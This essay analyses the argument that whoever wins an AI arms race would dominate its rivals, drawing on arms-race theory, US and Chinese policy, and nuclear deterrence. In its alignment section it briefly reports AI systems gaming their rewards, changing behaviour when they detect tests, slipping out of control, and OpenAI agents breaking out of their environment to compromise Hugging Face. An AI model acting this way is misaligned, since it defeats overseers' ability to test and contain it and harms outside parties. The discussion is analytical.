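# AI arms races and the argument that a winner would use its AI against rivals

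## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

An arms race is a competition in which rivals build up military power mainly in response to each other. Politicians, company executives and scholars now apply the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to the competition between the United States and China. For years, most people who spoke of an "AI race" did not say whether the prize was commercial leadership or something larger. From 2024, a more drastic idea spread: the first state to build sufficiently advanced AI could dominate all the others, so no state can risk coming second. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

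1. Advanced AI could give one party a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for its holder to defeat or subordinate all rivals, nuclear powers included.
2. Each party wants AI as a reliable tool that it alone controls.
3. Whoever gains the advantage will use that tool against its rivals.
4. Every party foresees this.

Therefore each party races, and none dares to slow down alone.

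The parties are usually states, but they could also be companies or factions within a government. Without a decisive advantage at stake, a state that came second would lose money and prestige but not its independence. If nobody can control the AI, no winner could use it against rivals. The conclusion resembles what international relations scholars call a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond.

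The argument's central concept is "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an edge great enough for complete world domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, came closest to stating the whole argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), where he concluded that the United States must win. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to human-level AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept most of the argument's premises but warn against such a project because they expect rivals to sabotage any state that seeks a monopoly.

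Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, explained the commission's proposal in an interview for Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025). He said that everyone is heading towards this technology and that it is critical for the United States to be the first mover. This is a claim about what rivals are doing as well as about what AI can do. Critics attacked the part about rivals, and the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence that the Chinese government meant to build such AI to gain a decisive advantage.

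Other critics reject different steps of the argument. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "dominance doctrine" corresponds roughly to the first three premises and assumes that whoever builds the most advanced AI will be able to keep control of it. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" expect AI to become just as powerful just as fast, but they think its makers will lose control of it. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will take over much human work without letting any one actor prevail over all the others, which in effect denies the first premise.

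Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that advocates of racing tend to conflate: that AI capable of conferring a decisive advantage is possible, and that the United States could build it under present conditions soon enough to justify the investment. Mateusz doubts the second claim and adds that even if it were true, it would not settle whether to race, because China would react. By Mateusz's account, *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, takes this last point further. It argues that if superintelligent AI gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and rational states know this, then a race raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and concentrates power at home.

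In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) likewise grant that the first country to build superintelligence might dominate the world. They still reject racing, because the United States might lose, the race might start a war, and the AI might escape everyone's control. They also doubt that China is racing at all.

### AGI, superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

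Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Definitions vary, and whether the race is nearly over depends partly on which one is used. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defined it much more strictly, as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". When OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia spoke openly of AGI's arrival. That is at least arguable under OpenAI's definition, but under the commission's it would mean that something close to superintelligence had arrived.

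Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might surpass people by as much as people surpass frogs or fieldmice. In most versions of the argument, the first premise depends on superintelligence or something near it. AGI matters mainly because a state that has it might quickly develop superintelligence.

The quick route is an intelligence explosion, also called recursive self-improvement: rapid, self-reinforcing progress that occurs when AI does the research that improves AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times. Much of the copies' work might be wasted, since experiments need chips and electricity as well as ideas, but even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of AI development into a year.

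The same arithmetic explains why small leads matter so much in the argument. A laboratory that runs at ten times the old pace for six months makes five years' worth of ordinary progress, while a rival still working at the old pace makes six months' worth. If the speed-up grows with each generation of AI, the gap widens further. Amadori and colleagues report that adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to become impossible to close. Aschenbrenner thinks that in such an explosion a lead of only months could decide the outcome.

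The speed of this process is uncertain. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, which Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half gave at least even odds that technological progress would become ten or more times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement, production and adoption. That objection applies more to weapons and factories than to software, which a laboratory can copy at once.

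### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment is the work of making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. It is difficult for at least two reasons that Rendall and colleagues set out. First, developers train AI systems partly by rewarding behaviour that stands in for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Second, such training shapes what a system does without revealing why it does it, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then very different behaviour afterwards. Testing offers only partial reassurance, because the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust what they do.

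Loss of control means that AI acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe three ways this could happen: people could depend on AI so heavily that they no longer direct it in practice, someone could release a dangerous system on purpose, or automated AI research could advance faster than its safeguards. They think an intelligence explosion run at full speed with present methods would probably lead to loss of control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The episode fell well short of full loss of control, because OpenAI could still respond and paused parts of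 its development work.

In this argument, alignment is a precondition for winning, because an AI that ignores its owner is useless as a weapon. But an AI can be aligned with its owner and still be dangerous to everyone else. Governments will want AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's, so a rival that solves alignment first is a more frightening adversary. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that other states have reason to fear a project whether it fails to control its AI or succeeds.

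### Three readings of the third premise

The claim that the winner will use its AI against rivals can mean that it could do so, that it probably would, or that its rivals fear it would. These three claims need different evidence and support different conclusions.

A winner with a decisive strategic advantage and control of its AI could, almost by definition, use that AI against its rivals. Every other state would then depend on the winner's goodwill. Many governments would find that intolerable in itself, and it gives them good reason to spy on rivals, protect their deterrents or seek agreements before anyone pulls ahead. But it does not establish how much danger they should accept in order to come first.

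Deciding whether to race requires an estimate of what the winner probably would do. Suppose, with invented figures, that racing lowers the chance of a rival's victory by 30 percentage points but adds 10 points to the chance that humanity loses control of AI, and that loss of control would be no worse than subjugation by the rival. Leaving aside the risk of war and the gains from winning oneself, racing then makes sense only if the probability that a victorious rival would use its advantage is above one third (10 divided by 30). If loss of control would be ten times as bad as subjugation, racing would not make sense even if the rival were certain to use its advantage. A recommendation to race therefore needs figures for the other risks and the claim that the winner probably would attack or coerce its rivals, not just that it could.

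To predict that states will race, we need only assume that each fears what the other would do, and that this fear outweighs its fear of losing control. The fear may be mistaken. Two governments that would never have attacked each other could still race because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. In that case, better information about intentions would do more good than speed. But the people who decide must actually have this fear, and whether they do is an empirical question. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers without direct experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

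Advocates and critics shift between these readings. Aschenbrenner writes that he does not know the Chinese leadership's intentions, and bases his case on its record and on what superintelligence would enable it to do. He expects better of the United States: once its victory was certain, it would offer China non-interference and a share in the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on the spread of the technology. Mateusz also doubts that Washington would attack, noting that it did not strike the Soviet Union in the 1950s to stop it catching up in nuclear arms. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom thinks that many of the things that stop humans from exploiting a decisive advantage would not restrain an AI acting for itself. His warning applies more to loss of control than to a government with an AI that obeys it.

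Much also depends on what counts as use. By Aschenbrenner's own account, China would have no option but to accept his offer. Beijing would see that as coercion, even without any fighting. Amadori and colleagues note that a winner could shut down all other AI programmes by threat or by force. If "use" includes pressure without force, the third premise becomes much easier to believe, but losing also becomes less terrible, which weakens the reason to gamble on coming first.

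### The position in late 2026

The front-runners are American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese laboratories remain close behind with far less computing power. An analysis reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* put the chipmaker Huawei's total computing capacity at four percent of Nvidia's in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. In September OpenAI announced that it had built what it calls an automated research intern. AI cannot yet conduct all AI research unaided, but in a 2026 statement that Clark reproduces, laboratory staff say leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research, and ask for the means to pace it.

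Two races are in progress, one between companies and one between states. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 over the first, which he described as a reckless contest between his employer and OpenAI. Companies in one country compete under a government that can require all of them to run safety tests or halt, and can punish those that cheat, so a company that obeys need not lose its place to one that doesn't. States have no such authority above them, as Hendrycks and colleagues stress, and must enforce any agreement themselves. They also fear losing their independence, whereas a company that comes second normally loses customers and investors. But if a company could itself gain a decisive strategic advantage, it could overpower its own government as well as its other rivals, and the law would no longer restrain it.

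The race between states also shields the race between companies from regulation. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out an American pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company also holds that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. Commercial motives also play a part. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

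Aschenbrenner expected the two races to merge. He forecast that the American government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence (summarised in Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024). The government, which is best placed to restrain the American companies, would then be competing in the race itself.

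## What an arms race is, and whether the AI competition is one

The argument predicts that rivals will race because they foresee what a winner would do. Checking that prediction requires some idea of what counts as racing, which scholars of war had studied for decades before anyone applied the term "arms race" to AI.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington, in "Arms Races" (1958), described an arms race as a peacetime build-up in which two states or coalitions compete by adding to their armaments, because their aims conflict or because they fear each other. Build-ups for other reasons do not count, such as when a state buys weapons to help an industry, to relieve unemployment, or to have a certain force it thinks it needs whatever others do. Huntington left the growth of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s off his list of 13 modern arms races because it apparently had nothing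 to do with any other fleet. Colin Gray's similar definition, in "The Arms Race Phenomenon" (1971), requires that the parties see each other as adversaries, build up or improve their arms quickly, and plan their forces taking into account what the other side has done and may do next.

Both definitions suggest testing for an arms race by asking whether one side would slow down if the other stopped. Commercial rivalry between nations fails this test. OpenAI would keep improving its models if every Chinese laboratory closed, because Anthropic and Google would still be competing for its customers. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* makes the related point that profit drives the leading AI companies, so revenue and market share are the best measures of who is winning.

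The spread of a general-purpose technology, which improves many kinds of work at once as electricity did, is different again. A country that electrifies its factories does not make its neighbours less safe, and may sell them cheaper goods. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) classed AI as a general-purpose technology. He granted that armed forces were adopting it but found that they spent far too little on it for an arms race. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly one percent of the American defence budget and said militaries were competing to adopt the technology best.

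Military budgets may be the wrong measure, though. The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion for AI in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Kyle Chan's congressional testimony, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026), put the spending plans of four American technology companies for 2026 at $650 billion. Huntington observed that states in the age of mercantilism competed to accumulate money because they could turn it into armies, and he thought this was in some respects the seventeenth-century equivalent of an arms race. If a government could turn commercial AI into military power as readily, the measure should include private data centres.

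An arms race is not always a mistake. According to Wikipedia's *Arms race*, the political scientist Charles Glaser identified three situations in which a state that wants only security should still arm: when attack is easier than defence, when the state is declining and its adversary rising, and when new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which it had the advantage. In other conditions, an arms race tends to waste money and worsen relations. Of the three situations, the last fits the United States best, because it relies on aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines that AI might find or disable. That is a good reason to work on AI, particularly on defences against it, but not a sufficient reason to build superintelligence first.

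### The security dilemma

Britain's navy before the First World War illustrates the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) explains that Britain needed a large fleet to protect its imports, but that fleet could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British government intended. Even a friendly British government could not have promised Germany much, because leaders cannot bind their successors.

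The more a state would lose by wrongly trusting a rival, the more sharply it feels the dilemma. Jervis gives the example of the American debate over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters replied that if the Russians got the weapon first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". If the first premise of the AI argument is true, every state is in the position the supporters described. It has to act on suspicion, because it can't wait for clear evidence as a state that could survive coming second can.

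Jervis held that two further conditions decide how bad the dilemma gets: whether attack or defence has the advantage, and whether an observer can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Together they give four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Peaceful states must arm as aggressors do, and in a crisis each side gains by striking first | States still alarm each other, but both can be fairly secure if neither demands too much |
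| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Aggression may succeed, but peaceful states can arm without alarming others and get warning of an attack | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and aggressors reveal themselves by buying them |

AI almost certainly belongs in the upper row. The same data centre can train models for drug discovery and for cyberattacks, and a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers patch them or intruders exploit them. Rendall and colleagues add that AI capability can't be counted like planes or missiles, so two governments may sincerely disagree about which of them is ahead. Jervis's best example of forces that do not provoke each other is the ballistic-missile submarine. One side's submarines are of little use for attacking the other's, so neither side needs to respond, however many the other builds. It is hard to think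 of anything comparable in AI, except perhaps work on making systems safer.

It is less certain whether AI favours attack or defence. It might favour attackers in biology, where one new pathogen could get past many defences, and still leave well-hidden nuclear forces intact. But what leaders believe about the balance can do as much harm as the balance itself. Before 1914 most of them expected attack to bring quick victory, so they armed heavily and hurried to mobilise once war looked likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. In Jervis's view, Europe would have been the safest of his four cases if its leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, and today's governments know far less about superintelligence than those leaders knew about machine guns.

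Jervis distinguishes two games that can look alike from outside. In a stag hunt, each player most wants everyone to cooperate, and only distrust prevents this. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by exploiting the other's restraint, so trust alone is not enough to secure cooperation. Two governments would be in a stag hunt if they feared losing control of AI more than they wanted to win, and in a prisoner's dilemma if each preferred victory to mutual restraint. Jervis notes that repeated play makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

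Analysts can also overlook the cooperative option. Jervis reproduces a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It did not consider the case in which neither built. Much of the American case for racing similarly compares a Chinese victory with an American one and leaves out the case in which neither country races.

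### Richardson's equations

The British mathematician and meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson expressed the spiral in a pair of equations, which appear in his posthumous book *Arms and Insecurity* (1960):

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two states' levels of armament, which one might measure by military spending, and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time, t. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure how strongly cost and fatigue slow each state's buildup, an effect that grows with its own arsenal. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead each state to arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

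Suppose that a, b, g and h all equal 1 and that both states start with no arms. If k and l are both 0.5, the build-up stops when 0.5y − x + 1 = 0 and 0.5x − y + 1 = 0, which happens when x and y are both 2. Each state's arms rise toward that level ever more slowly and level off there.

If k and l are 1.2 instead, the same calculation gives −5 for each side. An arsenal cannot be negative, so the race has no resting point. While the two states have equal arms, each side's arms grow at the rate 0.2x + 1, which rises with x. Each side has about 9 units of arms after five units of time, 32 after ten and 268 after twenty. In general, the race settles if ab is greater than kl, because drag then outweighs reaction, and grows without limit if kl is greater than ab.

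Jervis reaches the same result in words. Where defence is cheaper than attack, a state can restore its safety by adding fewer arms than its rival just added. The rival then needs to add even fewer in response, and the additions shrink until they stop. He thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914 well, when governments expected the attacker to win and reacted sharply to each other's military budgets.

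The equations are a poor guide to AI in several ways. Richardson's states react without thinking ahead, whereas the fourth premise is about foresight. The equations also assume that each state knows exactly what the other has and that neither ever runs out of money. Domestic motives, such as an industry's appetite for contracts, are lumped into g and h. There is no war or victory in the model, so the only result for a state that reaches 100 units first is that its rival arms faster.

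### Races with and without a finish line

That last omission matters most for the argument about AI. Most arms races have had no finish line. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany soon built similar battleships. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union had it four years later, but their competition continued for another four decades. A state that falls behind in such a contest can catch up, so a lag of some months does limited harm.

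A race has a finish line if the first to reach a certain point wins. The race to land people on the moon had one, but the loser gave up only prestige. The first premise also requires that the winner be able to stop everyone else from ever reaching the finish line. Otherwise, a state that builds superintelligence in March has an advantage only until its rival builds it in September.

A finish line also changes a state's best strategy. In Richardson's model, a weaker state gains something from every addition to its forces. In a race for a single decisive prize, a state with no real chance of arriving first gains nothing by speeding up slightly, and may do better to sabotage the leader or bargain. Compromise is also harder if whoever gets slightly ahead takes everything. The naval powers could agree on a ratio of battleships in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because a slightly smaller fleet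 was still useful.

Huntington had already considered this idea in the form of the "absolute weapon", which would make further military effort unnecessary whatever rivals did, and he was suspicious of it. He thought that states that set themselves such goals were usually hiding from their rivals how much superiority they wanted, or hiding from themselves that power is relative. Germany's rulers believed that their Army Law of 1893 would give them a force no other power could surpass. They turned to building a navy, found in 1911 that France and Russia together outmatched them on land, and had to enlarge the army in a hurry. Superintelligence could still turn out differently, but its advocates have to show why it would end the competition when earlier candidates did not.

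### Is the United States racing?

The United States is racing, judging by what its officials have said. The congressional commission's call in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme was only advice, but the executive branch has since used similar language. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that the country was in a race for global dominance in AI. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that a US pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth saying that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". In September 2026 President Trump declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and, as Rendall and colleagues record, insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

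These statements describe more than one kind of race. According to Transformer, important figures in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. On that view, the race ends when someone builds AGI, and restricting China's supply of advanced chips follows naturally. Several of Trump's advisers rejected the premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology rather than Chinese, which makes the race a contest for market share that could go on indefinitely.

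The administration's conduct fits Sacks's definition better than the commission's. It has repeatedly loosened export controls and has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, including a 25 percent fee, according to Fortune's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have an incentive to build its own. The policy can be defended on trade grounds, but it is much harder to reconcile with a belief that a few months of Chinese progress might end American independence, since governments do not usually let their enemies buy the main ingredient of a decisive weapon. Perhaps the president holds that belief and his officials do not, or perhaps the slogan was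 never meant so literally.

### What China appears to be pursuing

Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers' goal is to use AI across manufacturing, health care, research and public services, not to build AGI. He describes Chinese companies as running several races of their own: to make models cheaper and more efficient, to get people to adopt them, and to build AI into robots, cars and other machines. China's armed forces also want AI, as armed forces do everywhere.

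Chinese official documents support this reading. Transformer found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, the government's most comprehensive AI strategy. Its targets concern use, with more than 70 percent of the relevant users due to adopt smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, according to Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition*. In the five-year plan it released in March 2026, Beijing does mention general AI, but promises only to "explore development paths" towards it. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning body, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the usual Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests wide application rather than a machine that surpasses humans.

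Chinese scientists also disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will achieve it. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award in computing, believe that true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that spreading AI widely suits a country with strong industry, plenty of specialised data and fewer advanced chips.

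Spending also suggests that China is not racing to build AGI. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a state project to build AGI would require. Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. A government that expected these models to lead to a decisive weapon would probably stop this. Huntington remarked that a country with only an army cannot have an arms race with a country that has only a navy, because neither can match the other's forces. American companies that build ever larger models and Chinese companies that put cheap ones into factories are in a somewhat similar position.

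This evidence has limits. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. A government with a secret programme would not announce it in a five-year plan, although Rendall and colleagues observe that neither country yet shows the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. A country that cannot buy enough of the best chips will concentrate on efficiency and adoption whatever its aims, so China's present choices reveal less about its intentions than Chan's account might suggest. They show fairly well that China is not now racing to superintelligence, but not that it would decline to if it had the chips.

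Semiconductors are the exception, because there the two governments do react to each other as an arms race requires. Chan calls China's drive to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like". Beijing had pursued that aim for decades, but he says American restrictions under the first Trump administration, and again in 2022 and 2023, made it a national priority. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese makers had nearly 41 percent. China's latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the restrictions.

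### Who built the race story, and whether it could come true

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose essay "The most dangerous fiction" Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the widespread American belief that China is racing to superintelligence is a story "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Transformer's article, by one of his co-authors, traces the story to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

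Companies have since used the story for many purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. The data company Scale AI, whose chief executive urged Congress to counter Chinese spending on military AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the Trump administration's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the resulting belief that a country must give up oversight of AI to win the "Regulation Sacrifice".

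The record of lobbying shows that much of the alarm about Chinese AI came from people who would profit from it, so the alarm is weak evidence about China. It may still be justified, since plenty of people who sell nothing also worry about Chinese AI, and defence firms have sometimes warned of real threats. Rendall and colleagues compare the alarm to earlier episodes in which groups with inside information and a stake in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. A build-up that serves domestic industry is also not an arms race by Huntington's definition, even if its beneficiaries call it one.

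But a false belief that a race is under way can start one. In 1909 the British government suspected that Germany was building more battleships than it had announced, and ordered four extra dreadnoughts. The suspicion was groundless, but Germany then had to plan for the extra ships. Rendall and colleagues fear that China, which may not be racing on AI now, could likewise feel compelled to if the American narrative of a race takes hold.

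Richardson's equations give a rough idea of how large the error must be. In the calm case, k and l are 0.5 and both sides settle at 2. Suppose that one government, because of faulty intelligence or lobbying, believes its rival has 2.4 times the arms it really has. Its reaction to each real unit is then 0.5 × 2.4, or 1.2. Both sides still settle, the mistaken state at 5.5 and the other, which sees its rival's arms correctly, at 3.75. If both governments make the same error, both reactions rise to 1.2 and their arms grow without limit, although neither state's aims have changed.

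In late 2026 the competition looks more like the case with one mistaken government. Washington talks of a race to dominance, while Beijing has responded mainly by building up its chip industry. The American talk of a race has already had some effect on debate in China. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, shortly after the White House released its Action Plan, a Chinese participant complained that the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If Beijing does come to share the American view, the first signs will probably be actions rather than speeches, with Chinese laboratories no longer giving away their best models and the state starting to gather the country's scarce computing power in one place.

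## Decisive strategic advantage and how AI might give one

A race to build superintelligence has a winner only if the first to build it can stop everyone else from doing so, and Bostrom's standard of complete world domination is about that demanding. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his definition, which includes "technological and other advantages", so wealth or skill at persuasion would count as well as military power. These advantages must be sufficient against the whole world, so a state that could overwhelm its strongest rival, but not a coalition of the others, would not meet the standard.

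Later writers often use a looser phrase. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. That comparison suggests a weaker advantage than Bostrom meant, because the United States did not dominate the world when it was the only country with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. The Soviet Union kept its hold on Eastern Europe, blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and built its own bomb.

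At least three different degrees of advantage go by similar names.

| Degree | What the holder can do | What a rival can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Useful edge** | Win more often or more cheaply in some kinds of fighting or spying | Fight on, and copy the edge | Azerbaijan's early use of drones in Nagorno-Karabakh |
| **Dominance** | Defeat any rival's conventional forces | Threaten nuclear retaliation if its survival is at stake | The United States against North Korea |
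| **Decisive strategic advantage** | Defeat or subordinate every rival, nuclear powers included | Nothing that would change the outcome | None so far |

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to turning dominance into a decisive strategic advantage. The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to explain why in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has been unable to make the Kim family give them up despite having thousands more warheads. Fearon compares great-power conflict before the bomb to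 a wrestling match, which size and strength decide. He compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side may outbid the stronger if it cares more about the outcome.

### Turning months into a generation

Aschenbrenner illustrates a decisive advantage with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had one of the largest armies in the world, but an American-led coalition routed it in a ground war that lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. The coalition's guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better tank sights put it perhaps only a generation ahead in technology. Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of a few years at most in superintelligence could give an equally large military advantage.

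How long a lead this would take depends on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a generation means 20 years of progress at the old pace. If AI makes the front-runner's research ten times faster, the front-runner gains nine years on its rival for each year the rival lacks such AI, so it needs a lead of about 27 months. If AI makes its research 40 times faster, it needs a lead of about six months.

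The advantage is also temporary. If nobody stops a rival that is six months behind, it will invent each new weapon about six months after the front-runner did. In that time the front-runner has to design its weapons, build enough of them, fit them into its armed forces and win.

Fearon points out that industrial bottlenecks would remain even if an AI had a brilliant design for a drone swarm. People would still have to build the factories and settle thousands of small questions about production and use, often against the wishes of others in the same organisation. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, made a similar point when Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed him for OpenAI's *AI and International Security* (2026), saying that someone whose jaw is wired shut cannot eat a feast. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* argues that armed forces need models that suit their tasks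 more than they need the newest ones, so the decisive advantage may go to whichever country puts AI into service fastest. China, the world's largest manufacturer, might then get more out of slightly older AI than the United States gets out of the best.

Advocates of racing reply that superintelligence would also design the factories and run the robots that work in them. That may be so, but existing factories would have to build the first robots, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that robotics has progressed comparatively slowly. Cyberattacks don't require new factories or robots, so they are the most plausible quick route to an advantage.

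Another weakness of the Gulf War comparison is that Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The coalition's victory is therefore an example of dominance, but we can learn little from it about how to defeat nuclear powers like China or Russia.

### Disarming a nuclear power

A state has a second-strike capability if it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. Goldstein and Salib note in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025) that both superpowers had one for most of the Cold War, so either could expect destruction if it attacked the other. According to Fearon, AI could end this condition in two ways. It could let a state destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival fires them, or stop practically all of them in flight.

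Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could both disable a rival's nuclear forces and shoot down the missiles it launches. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, tiny drones that sabotage nuclear forces behind enemy lines, and robot factories that make thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Fearon doubts that any of this would work reliably enough for a government to risk a nuclear strike on its cities.

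**Cyberattack on command systems.** An attacker would have to get into networks that are air-gapped, meaning cut off from all others, and be sure that its code would work at the chosen moment. Fearon expects states to tighten such precautions as AI improves, and suggests that they could protect radio orders by combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes. The Stuxnet worm did cross an air gap to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. But engineers can repair a disabled network, so the attacker would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished. Even in the short run, cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell them what to do if the government no longer exists.

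**Finding submarines and mobile missiles.** The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines that rivals cannot find. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if, by 2030, AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster. The field would then make a century's worth of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, detection science would be fifty years ahead of what the submarine's designers expected at the end of its service life. One possible way to improve detection is with superconductors, which can sense the slight magnetic disturbance of a metal hull but need extreme cold. AI has shown some promise in the search for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

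An attacker that had found a rival's submarines would still have to destroy all of them, along with every mobile launcher, bomber and buried store of warheads, at nearly the same time. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the failures are independent, the attacker has only a 37 percent chance of destroying all 100. To have a 99 percent chance of complete success, its chance of missing any given launcher would have to be only 1 in 10,000. In practice, failures would often happen together, because one unnoticed flaw in a sensor or a missile could save dozens of launchers. Fearon stresses that nobody could find such flaws by rehearsing the attack, and he does not see how even a very capable AI could estimate the odds.

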